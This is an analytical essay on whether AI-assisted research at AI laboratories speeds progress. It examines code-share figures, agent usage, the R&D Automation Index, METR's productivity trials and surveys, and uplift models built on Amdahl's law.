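# Does Faster AI-Assisted Research Produce More Capable AI? Throughput, Research Taste and Human Judgement

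## What lies between more research output and a more capable model?

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of producing AI models that can do more than earlier ones, or as much with less computing power. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do it at the largest scale, and until recently their staff did nearly all of it by hand. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how this changed at the company. People typed the code for the first Claude models. From 2023 they copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 they gave whole files, and then hours of work, to agents, which are models that run code and take many steps without a person guiding each one. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase.

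Code is a fairly indirect input to AI progress. A laboratory can write several times as much code and still release a model no better than it would have otherwise, because an idea has to go through many other steps before it changes what a model can do.

### One idea on its way to a training run

Suppose a researcher has an idea for improving sparse attention. Attention is the part of a language model that relates each word of a text to the other words, and the computing power it needs grows steeply as texts get longer. Sparse attention skips most of these comparisons. The researcher suspects that a new way of choosing which comparisons to skip would save computing power and lose little accuracy.

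Researchers first have to decide whether to work on the attention mechanism or on something that might improve the model more, such as the training data. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers how they work, and one described spending a good while working out what the important problem is and where there is "some headroom to make some progress". This planning seems to take up little of a project's time, although six of the eight stressed how much depends on it. Researchers then design the experiment, deciding how large a test model to train, what to compare it with, and what result would count as success.

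Writing the code used to take the longest. One interviewee had spent at least a month on variants of sparse attention alone. Owen showed the group a sample task in which an AI agent adds sparse attention to an existing model, trains it a little further and measures the result. The same interviewee thought an agent capable of this would take over 60% of the job, while another estimated that it would save hours or days in a project of several months. Two years later, Anthropic reports that Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out well-specified experiments, so this stage has probably shrunk more than any other.

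The finished code then has to wait for chips to run on. Most of a laboratory's R&D compute is experimental compute, which is used to try out ideas rather than to train the models it releases. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI put about 90% of its R&D compute into experiments in 2024 and 10% into final training runs. Writing code faster doesn't shorten the wait for chips, and may lengthen it because programmers submit more jobs.

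If the sparse version scores worse, the idea may be bad, or the code may have a bug. One of Owen's interviewees raised this as a difficulty with delegation, since a researcher told by an agent that a method failed may not know whether the method is at fault or the agent made a mistake. Another said that the hardest bugs are those that raise no error and just give wrong numbers.

A method that scores well on a small test model may not work as well on a large one. In April 2026, Anthropic's agents found a strong method for one AI safety problem, but the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size the company releases. The opposite also happens, and a laboratory that tests only at small scale will discard methods that work only on large models. One researcher told Owen of training methods that had never worked on small models and now work on large ones.

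The last step is the merge, when somebody has to decide whether sparse attention goes into the recipe for the next large training run. Many other changes, developed separately, are also candidates, and they may not work well together. Two changes that each save 5% alone may not save 10% together. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, breaks the whole cycle into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it end to end). It lists decisions such as whether to scale up a particular training recipe as separate tasks, because people disagree about how soon AI will make them well. Anthropic has since applied the same scale to its own work and put none of it at level 5, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports.

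### Five quantities that can come apart

*Research throughput* is the amount of research work a laboratory does in a given time, measured in code, tasks or experiments, whatever its value. *Uplift* is how many times more work a person gets done with AI than they would without it. Throughput can rise without any uplift, for example if the company hires more people or the same feature now takes twice as many lines of code. Anthropic concedes that its own count of merged code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Uplift is also harder to measure than throughput, because nobody can observe the same person in the same week both with and without AI.

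*Algorithmic efficiency* is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If this year's methods reach last year's level with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Cunningham and colleagues report that the time needed to train a model as capable as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The rate of improvement seems to depend on scale, as they also cite evidence of gains of 2.5 times a year at frontier scale and 1.5 times a year for small models.

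Uplift does not necessarily contribute to any of this. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand, work that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. But a more reliable API does not by itself reduce the compute that the next model needs. Extra compute for experiments does not guarantee better algorithms either, because a laboratory that doubles its chips but runs uninformative experiments on them will learn little more than before.

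A *capability gain* is an improvement in what the next model can do, as measured by tests or use. Higher algorithmic efficiency doesn't guarantee one. To a first approximation, capability depends on algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, so a company that triples its efficiency and cuts its training compute to a third gets the same model for less money. Cunningham and colleagues point out that efficiency could accelerate without capability doing so if models were nearing some ceiling. They also distinguish the narrow capabilities useful for improving algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI might improve quickly at optimisation problems with easily checked answers and much more slowly elsewhere.

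### Research taste

When experimental compute leads to better algorithms, it is largely because of research taste. Taste is the ability to choose problems worth solving, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. This three-part definition comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which distinguishes taste from implementation, meaning writing code, debugging and running experiments. With sparse attention, taste covers deciding to work on attention, choosing a test that could prove the idea wrong, and judging whether a poor score comes from a bad idea or a bug.

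Jaffe and Sherburn measure the experimental part. If an expert needs 20 hours on a GPU (the kind of chip that trains AI models) to reach some score, and a model directing the same kind of experiments needs 10, the model has a *compute multiplier* of 2. Doubling taste in this sense has the same effect as running every experiment twice as fast. Having twice as many chips would not have quite the same effect, because a longer series of experiments gives more chances to learn from each result before planning the next.

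Not all writers define research taste in the same way. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a benchmark that compares the research choices of AI agents with those of human research communities, includes choosing what to read, which problems to pursue and which methods to try, but not interpreting results. A model could do well under this definition and badly under one that includes interpretation.

### Amdahl's law

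In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl set out how much a program gains from extra processors when only part of it can use them. The same sum applies to a research project. Let *p* be the share of the work that AI speeds up and *s* the factor by which it does so. The remaining 1 − *p* takes as long as before, and the gain for the whole project is

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If 80% of the work becomes 10 times faster, the whole project becomes 1/(0.2 + 0.08) = 3.6 times faster. A ten-week project then takes 2.8 weeks, two of which are spent on the part that didn't speed up. Making the 80% a hundred times faster raises the overall speed-up only to 1/(0.2 + 0.008) = 4.8, and no improvement in that part can raise it past 1/0.2 = 5. Halving the time spent on the other 20%, with the 80% still 10 times faster, gives 1/(0.1 + 0.08) = 5.6, which is more than any speed-up of the 80%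 alone could achieve.

Anthropic says that it has already met the effect: as Claude produced more code, human review of that code became a new bottleneck.

The formula assumes a fixed mix of work, which weakens it as a forecast. When coding takes almost no effort, researchers may run experiments they would never have bothered to write, or keep several projects going while each waits for chips, either of which would change *p*. The formula also measures only time, so it doesn't account for a project that finishes in 2.8 weeks but contributes nothing because the idea was poor.

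Cunningham and colleagues find a similar ceiling in the algorithms themselves. They consider a training process with two necessary parts, each initially using half the compute, where AI helps to improve only one. Even if that part came to need no compute at all, the whole process would be only twice as efficient. They expect this to produce "growth spurts", which stall unless AI begins to help with the other part as well. They guess that the boosts will be larger where checking takes few resources, as in making a trained model run faster, than in choosing a model's architecture, where a proper test takes many.

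### Two measures of capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that Epoch AI calculates for a model from its results on many benchmarks, or standard tests. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced seven additions to the set in July. A point on the index has no everyday meaning, but estimates that Cunningham and colleagues take from Epoch's work imply that ten times the training compute goes with a score about 15 points higher. A rise in the index can therefore come from more chips as easily as from better research.

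METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR times skilled people on a set of software and research tasks, runs the models on the same set, and estimates the task length at which each model reaches that rate. The horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone, and models are usually much faster than people on the tasks they solve. The estimates are imprecise. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026) gave 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. In a later analysis, METR (2026) counted only about 230 tasks in the set, none over 30 hours long. Epoch AI objects more to the content of the tasks than to their length, because fine-tuning a small model is very different from coordinating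 five projects across a million lines of code with no clear criterion of success.

### The two claims in dispute

Anthropic argues that AI progress depends mostly on how easily researchers can carry out their ideas. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, come years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which is work Claude is good at. The company reasons that even if models never acquire research taste, people who spend their time setting direction can each steer far more work than before, and the gains still compound.

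The counterargument is that the work people have not delegated to AI sets the pace. Anthropic itself raises the objection that choosing which problems to work on may matter most, and calls it "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods can produce that ability. *IdeaTaste* starts from the same idea, that good execution is valuable only when the research is worth doing, and finds that agents fall well short of the taste of human communities. Under Amdahl's law, human judgement takes up a larger share of the remaining time as AI gets better at the rest of the work.

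People on either side can accept the same figures for code but disagree about whether many attempts can replace a few well-chosen ones. That depends on how much compute each attempt uses and how much AI labour can improve the attempts themselves. The researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* disagreed about how large that improvement would be. Abundant AI labour might make every experiment as informative as the best ones are today, but some of them expected the effect to be small. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the economists behind the model of recursive self-improvement, wrote in a note for METR that the model's most uncertain relationship is how much algorithmic progress speeds up as AI becomes more capable.

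## How much more work do AI laboratories do with AI?

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on how much of their research they now do with AI. Almost all of these figures come from internal records, and each company chose its own definitions, so readers need to know how each figure was calculated before comparing them.

### Code

Anthropic reports that Claude writes more than 80% of its code, measured as the share of lines merged into production that it can trace to Claude. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have publicly given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The company considers 80% conservative because its tracing misses some of Claude's lines, and the remaining lines include files generated by other software rather than by people.

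Anthropic also counts the lines that each engineer merges per day. This number stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. (The introduction to the same article gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, which would include a year when output was already growing.)

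If Claude wrote 80% of the code and engineers merged eight times as much as in 2024, the remaining 20% is still 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024. It seems unlikely that people are typing more code than they did then, and one employee told colleagues they had not written any for about five months. The remainder is probably mostly generated files and lines by Claude that the company failed to trace. This calculation is rough because the 80% figure covers the whole codebase, while the eightfold increase is for a typical engineer.

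Anthropic doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they produce, so they have little reason to pad their code, though Claude may still write longer code than a person would. Many but not all staff believe that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is about equal now. If they are right, part of the growth came from code below the company's usual standard. Code output has also grown outside the AI laboratories. GitHub, the platform that hosts most of the world's software, received about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, a rate of roughly 14 billion a year. Anthropic's eightfold rise may therefore reflect what coding agents do at any software company more than anything particular to AI research.

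Kwa (2026), of METR, thinks the eightfold figure still has strong implications. He assumes that each new line of code is as good and as concise as one from before 2025, and makes standard economic assumptions about research work. Under these assumptions, every model he tried puts the uplift of Anthropic's researchers from coding agents alone above 2. Others at METR disagree with him, and the assumption about lines of code is hard to accept in full because Anthropic expects its count to overstate the gain in productivity.

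Some of the extra code doesn't replace human work. Anthropic's examples of work that would not have happened otherwise include the 800 API fixes of April 2026, exploratory tools and long-postponed clean-up. The supervising engineer estimated the fixes at four years of labour, but nobody would have spent that long on them. Counting them as four years saved would therefore make an estimate of uplift far too high, although the fixes were presumably worth having.

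### Running agents

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median member of its research organisation made only modest use of coding agents at the start of the year. By mid-August the median member was using more than $600 worth a day, at the prices that outside customers pay, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000 worth. The flagship model in the family OpenAI released in July costs $30 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), so $600 buys 20 million output tokens (OpenAI, *GPT‑5.6*, 2026). Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, said that the chart of this daily use best illustrates how agents took off at OpenAI in 2026, and that nearly everyone else had gone through the same change.

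Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours than its researchers worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. That is almost 25 hours, or roughly one agent running day and night for each researcher. "Researcher" here includes people who manage projects or build infrastructure. An agent may finish a day's programming in an hour or spend the whole hour on an approach that fails, so its hours are not equivalent to a person's. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reasonably concludes that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

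Anthropic says about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August, according to Mint.

These agents use computing power for inference, which means running a trained model rather than training one. In July OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to inference for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI did not give the starting share, but it must have been 1% or less, because a share can't exceed 100%. A rise from 0.01% to 1% would leave almost all the research compute for other work, whereas a rise from 0.5% to 50% would put half of it into running coding agents. Over the same six months, the agents' token use inside the company grew about 22-fold. OpenAI adds that neither number measures research progress on its own.

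The number of experiments is a more direct measure of research. In August 2026, experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached their highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. They rose along with the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. But the company's available compute also grew significantly over the period, which would have allowed more experiments even without Codex.

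OpenAI also sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of R&D tasks. In January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share of the output. Counting tokens probably understates how much agents help with planning, because a decision to drop a project takes a sentence, while its code may take thousands of lines.

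One of OpenAI's more persuasive figures is the drop in questions that researchers post in one of the main internal channels where they ask other teams for technical support. The company knows of no other human-run channel where questions have risen to match. Several teams that held office hours for people with failing experiments saw attendance decline, and one has stopped holding them. Token counts rise even when an agent's answers are bad, but researchers would presumably go back to their colleagues if the answers didn't work.

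### Sessions and tasks that succeed

Both companies also estimate how often their agents succeed. At Anthropic, a Claude model reads the records of Claude Code sessions and marks a session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. The company sorts tasks into trivial, routine, substantial and open-ended. Open-ended tasks have no clear specification, and the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. Claude's success rate on these tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier.

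In one such case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little more than some text about the incident. Claude went through the running jobs, changed one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two or three days.

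The 76% figure depends on the judgement of a model from the same family as the agent. If the agent makes a subtle mistake that Claude models tend to overlook, the judge may overlook it too, and a busy user may not correct it. Anthropic warns that the rate also depends on the mix of tasks. Staff may have learned which open-ended problems suit Claude and kept the others for themselves, which would raise the rate. Or they may have given Claude harder problems as they came to trust it, in which case the figure understates the improvement.

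In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and on 6 September it said it had reached it, citing its own success rates as part of the evidence. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. To measure success, OpenAI uses an AI classifier to review the tasks that researchers gave to agents. It groups the tasks by how long a person would have needed and excludes those with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July in several of these groups.

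Among successful tasks of four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one intervention from a person. This is consistent with the milestone, whose definition allows for human direction. But the definition also mentions tasks of a few days, which are several times longer, and OpenAI notes that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex. Such an intern can save a researcher a lot of work, but somebody still has to supervise it. Leaving out the uncertain cases may also make the results look better than they are, because agents can often check their own work on tasks with clear outcomes.

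The two companies' success rates cannot be compared because the companies define success differently. Suppose agents succeed at 80 tasks out of 100, and a person had to step in on 45 of the 80. OpenAI's method gives a success rate of 80%. Anthropic doesn't count sessions that needed correction as successes, so its method could give a rate as low as 35% for the same work.

### A fixed test on training code

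A fixed test avoids the problem of a changing mix of tasks. Every time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The code must still pass the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites, runs and times the code, then tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it run 4 times faster.

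Anthropic warns that 52 is not a speed-up of real training, because the multiple depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. If a program spends 90 of its 100 minutes on an unnecessary step, deleting that step makes it 10 times faster. Engineers have presumably removed most such waste from the code for a laboratory's largest training runs, so the same skill would speed up that code much less. Anthropic puts more weight on how models compare with each other and with a person on the same task. The comparison with a person is also limited, since someone given a week might get well past 4.

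OpenAI has a broader set of internal tests based on real research tasks, such as debugging research systems, optimising training recipes and improving another model. GPT‑5.6 Sol, the flagship of the July release, scored 57.9% on the combined index, compared with 41.7% for its predecessor, GPT‑5.5. OpenAI describes the improvement as "accelerating internal research across the board", but a test score isn't enough to establish that. Results also varied widely between tests, with Sol scoring 68.3% on debugging but only 9.7% on NanoGPT, where the cheaper model Terra scored 14.5%. An average, or one impressive test result like Anthropic's, can therefore be a poor guide to how well a model does individual research tasks.

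### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype of its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of Anthropic's AI R&D Claude performs and how independently. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 to AL5. As Mint explains, at AL3 the AI collaborates, doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5 it would do everything from finding the problem to deploying the solution.

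For sparse attention, a researcher at AL3 might tell the agent which comparisons to skip and check each stage of the work. At AL4 the researcher might ask for a version of the model that handles long texts with less computation, and look over the result. At AL5 the agent would take on this work without being asked. "Leads" is a somewhat generous word for AL4, since a person still chooses the task.

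By August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D. Mint reports that the share was less than 1% in February, while Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports 1% in March. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes a rise from "effectively nothing" at the start of the year. By all three accounts, nearly all the growth took place within about half a year. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so Claude collaborated on roughly another two-thirds of the work.

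Anthropic made the estimates by having its own models rate Slack messages and other internal documents. What people write about their work may differ from how they do it. A researcher who discusses a project at length with colleagues may appear to direct it more closely than one who says nothing and checks every line. Raters must also judge where close direction ends and supervision begins, and a small change in working habits could move many tasks across that boundary at once. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to internal systems and data comparable to that of its employees. If the evaluators rated a sample of the same records, they could show how much the result depends on the rater.

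Even if the ratings were perfect, the share of tasks Claude leads could rise because the laboratory took on new tasks. Suppose a laboratory has 100 tasks, all led by people, then adds 35 that it would never have attempted without AI and lets Claude lead them. Claude now leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, although people do as much as before. Anthropic's clean-up work suggests that new tasks like these could account for some of the rise. The index can't distinguish this from Claude taking over tasks that people used to lead.

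### Activity, completed tasks and responsibility

Lines of code, tokens, agent-hours and inference compute measure activity, which can grow simply because agents have become cheap and convenient to run. The session success rates and the test on training code measure completed tasks, so they are better evidence of useful work, but only on tasks that people had already chosen. The R&D Automation Index measures responsibility, meaning how closely a person has to direct the work. OpenAI's research-intern milestone combines a claim about completed tasks with one about responsibility, and sets a fairly low standard for responsibility.

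None of these figures measures gains in capability. OpenAI's coding inference had grown 100-fold by July, yet its safety report on GPT‑5.6 placed the new models below its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Anthropic's figures are smaller the more directly they measure research progress. Its engineers merge eight times as many lines of code as in 2024, and its research staff estimated in March that they produced about four times as much with AI. But in August the company did not yet believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

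## How much faster do people work with AI?

Researchers can estimate uplift by asking workers how much difference AI makes, or by running a randomised trial, in which chance determines whether someone may use AI for a given task. METR has done both, and workers report much larger gains than its trials have measured.

### A slowdown that felt like a speed-up

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. METR recruited 16 open-source software developers. On average, they had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, typically bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they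 could use AI on each task. Because the developers listed their tasks beforehand, they could not look more productive with AI by writing longer code or splitting one task into several.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Before the trial they expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Outside economists had predicted a saving of 39%, and outside machine-learning specialists 38%.

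The developers could tell fairly well which tasks would take longer, and their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they misjudged how long the same task would have taken without AI, which they had to imagine because they did each task only one way. Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which they may have mistaken for speed.

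A time saving of 20% corresponds to an uplift of 1.25, and a 19% slowdown to an uplift of 0.84, so the developers overstated their uplift by a factor of about 1.5. The trial's estimate of what AI can do is out of date, but the trial still matters because METR knows of no other study that has compared a survey with a field experiment on the same people and the same measure. Even in 2025, it covered a difficult setting for AI, because the developers knew their code extremely well. Becker and colleagues thought AI might greatly speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

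### Developers who won't work without AI

In August 2025 METR (2026) began a second trial with newer tools. It included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out the possibility that AI made no difference. METR believes that AI was helping developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but it regards the trial as very weak evidence of how much more.

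Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which was a problem for the trial. More of them turned it down because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI, and those who did presumably expected a lot from AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

Suppose a developer has seven two-hour tasks that AI doesn't speed up, and one task that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. All eight take 34 hours without AI and 16 with it, an uplift of 2.1x. If the developer keeps the long task out of the trial, the other seven take 14 hours with or without AI, so the trial shows no uplift.

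METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so people gave up less money by refusing, but METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause. Some participants didn't finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran an agent on one task while working on another, so they couldn't easily say how long each had taken.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the time that AI saves these developers. The value of that time is less certain, because the long task in the example, like Anthropic's 800 API fixes, might never have been done by hand. Even if every developer took part in a trial and submitted every task, researchers would still have to decide how much such tasks are worth.

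### What people report

METR (2026) tried to ask directly about value in a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers, between February and April 2026. It asked how many months they would have needed without AI to match the value of their last month's work. It also asked them to suppose that their team had to replace them with people who had the same skills but no AI, and "how many copies of you would it need to hire". Finally, it asked what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The medians of the three measures ranged from 1.4 to 2. When METR asked instead how much longer the work itself would have taken, the median was 3.

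METR found a meaningful gap between the answers to two questions about value that should have agreed more closely. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to deliver last month's value should also say that they would have produced about half of it without AI. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The 2025 estimate is close to the 1.25 that developers in the first trial believed they had achieved, but those developers had slowed down, so the similarity doesn't make the estimate accurate. The survey does cover a much wider range of people and work.

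METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any subgroup. They knew about the earlier trial, and METR tentatively thinks this made their answers more accurate, though they may have overcorrected or done different work. METR also examined seven people who claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two measures. It found public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase in value.

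The sample also has weaknesses. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, many other respondents came from its staff's professional networks, and people with strong views on AI may have been more willing to answer a long survey. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, but METR treats this as only weak support for the reported gains because employers receive most of the benefit of faster work.

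Anthropic's staff reported a larger gain in a March 2026 poll of 130 employees across its research teams. By Anthropic's summary, the poll asked how much output they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. According to the model's system card, a document describing its tests and risks, the geometric mean was also about four times, and the answers varied widely. Anthropic describes the poll's method in the system card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, but the blogger thezvi points out in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that the extended staff survey in that card was also about Mythos Preview.

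The 2026 poll's question was more careful than the one in Anthropic's earlier *Claude at Work Survey* of 132 of its engineers and researchers. The earlier survey asked "How does Claude currently affect your productivity?" and offered answers such as getting 20–40% more done in the same time, but it didn't specify what respondents should compare themselves with. The 2026 poll specified a world without AI models as the comparison and tried to exclude projects that people took on only because of AI.

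Anthropic nevertheless expects that the true uplift in March was somewhat lower than 4. It thinks many respondents may not have considered the subtleties of the question or the possible biases in their answers, and it cites METR's finding that developers overestimate their gains. If Anthropic's staff overstated their uplift by the same factor as the developers METR studied in 2025, the true figure would be about 2.7. But there is no particular reason to expect the same factor, because Anthropic's researchers had far more practice with much better agents.

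Anthropic's checks on individual results give another reason for caution. In the first weeks of internal use, staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. When Anthropic followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than staff had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic admits that it checked only the positive claims, so it would have missed any contributions that staff had underrated.

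### Five times the tasks, 1.4 times the value

Even someone who correctly judges the speedup on every task can overstate their uplift if AI changes which tasks they do. Suppose an engineer has two types of task. Type A takes an hour and is worth 1. Type B also takes an hour but is worth only 0.1, so without AI the engineer never does it. AI cuts the time for A to 0.8 hours and for B to 0.05 hours, or three minutes. If the engineer still has eight A tasks a day, those now take 6.4 hours, which leaves 1.6 hours for 32 B tasks.

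| Eight-hour day | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tasks | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| B tasks | 0 | 32 | – |
| All tasks | 8 | 40 | 5 |
| Value | 8 | 11.2 | 1.4 |

With AI, the engineer does five times as many tasks and produces 1.4 times the value. The engineer could truthfully say that today's work would have taken 40 hours without AI, five times as long as it took with AI.

METR (2026) separates three measures that people confuse. *Uplift on old tasks* is how long the tasks people did before AI take without it, divided by how long they take with it. In the example this is 8/6.4 = 1.25. *Uplift on new tasks* is the same ratio for the tasks people do now, or 40/8 = 5. *Uplift in value* is the 1.4 in the last row of the table. METR shows that, under some simplifying assumptions, uplift in value is at least uplift on old tasks and at most uplift on new tasks. The measure for old tasks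 leaves out the benefit of switching to work that AI has sped up. The measure for new tasks uses the time this work would take by hand, but without AI people would have done something more valuable instead.

The three measures diverge as AI becomes better at some tasks than at others. In another of METR's examples, an engineer needs both documents and code changes, and AI speeds up only the code changes. If it makes those five times faster, the gains are 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks.

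The ordering depends on people choosing their work well. With AI, an hour of B tasks yields a value of 2 and an hour of A tasks yields 1.25, so the engineer is right to fill the afternoon with B. If each B task were worth 0.01, the same day would produce a value of only 8.32, or 1.04 times as much as without AI. Doing two more A tasks instead, if there were any, would have produced 10. People can easily make the mistake of choosing low-value tasks when those tasks are quick and pleasant. Kwa gives examples from METR, including building a tool that diagrams the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing all of a project's statistics to check one result.

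METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that somebody does only because AI has made it quick, and that is worth much less than the time saved. An earlier study of Anthropic's staff found that 8.6% of their tasks in Claude Code were minor fixes that they would usually have put off.

Anthropic's poll tried to avoid this problem by asking about projects that people would have worked on anyway, but the mix of tasks can still change within a project. A researcher who would have studied the same training method without AI may now make ten extra charts and a web page for the results. METR guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys estimate how long their current tasks would take without AI, which is uplift on new tasks. It gives the example of someone who spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the week's work would take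 36 + 120 = 156 hours, a speed-up of 3.9. A person could therefore report almost exactly the median from Anthropic's poll after using AI only to build an unimportant website.

### A faster part of the job

People may also assume that their whole job has sped up as much as their coding. By Amdahl's law, faster coding alone could let them do the same work four times faster only if coding took at least three-quarters of their time before AI.

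Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold productivity gain, in the strictest sense, as equivalent to every employee doing all their work four times as fast, including thinking and meetings. Having four times the staff would be much less useful, partly because more people have to coordinate. If Redwood Research believed AI provided the strict fourfold gain, it would shorten its median forecast for AI that automates coding from four years to about 1.3. It thinks a fourfold gain is very unlikely, and its best guess is about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. It has little confidence in these numbers, but believes well-informed Anthropic employees would put the figure closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

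Kwa arrives at a higher estimate by starting from output instead of opinions. He takes the eightfold rise in merged code per engineer and asks what it implies for the whole job. In his simplest model, research output is

*Y* = *C*^β × *O*^(1−β),

where *C* is the amount of code, *O* is the amount of everything else, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If code rises by a factor *M* and everything else stays the same, uplift is *M*^β. With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, this gives √8, or 2.83.

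The result depends surprisingly little on how well extra code can substitute for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers move their time to other tasks as coding gets faster. Producing eight times as much code then requires coding about 23 times faster, and the time this frees gives an uplift of 2.75. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend nearly all day coding, so they need to code only about 4 times faster, and the uplift is 3.07. Under a strict limit like the one in Amdahl's law, where extra code is useless without more of everything else, sensible researchers would not even have doubled their code.

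But the estimate is quite sensitive to β, which Kwa sets at a half because people he asked found that reasonable. If researchers spent a third of their time coding before AI, uplift falls to exactly 2, and if they spent a fifth, it falls to 1.52, about the same as Redwood Research's guess. Kwa acknowledges that a more thorough analysis should vary β.

The estimate would also be lower if AI makes code longer. In METR's first trial, developers who completed tasks both with and without AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines with it. Using a middle value of 1.83, Kwa reduces the eightfold rise to about 4.4. Combining this adjustment with a version of the model in which AI speeds up routine code more than critical code gives an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08. He doubts that longer code explains so much of the rise, because output kept growing after AI already wrote most of the code,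 and he settles on an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. The model also relies on the assumption that researchers divide their time sensibly, so it would overstate uplift if they write code because they enjoy it.

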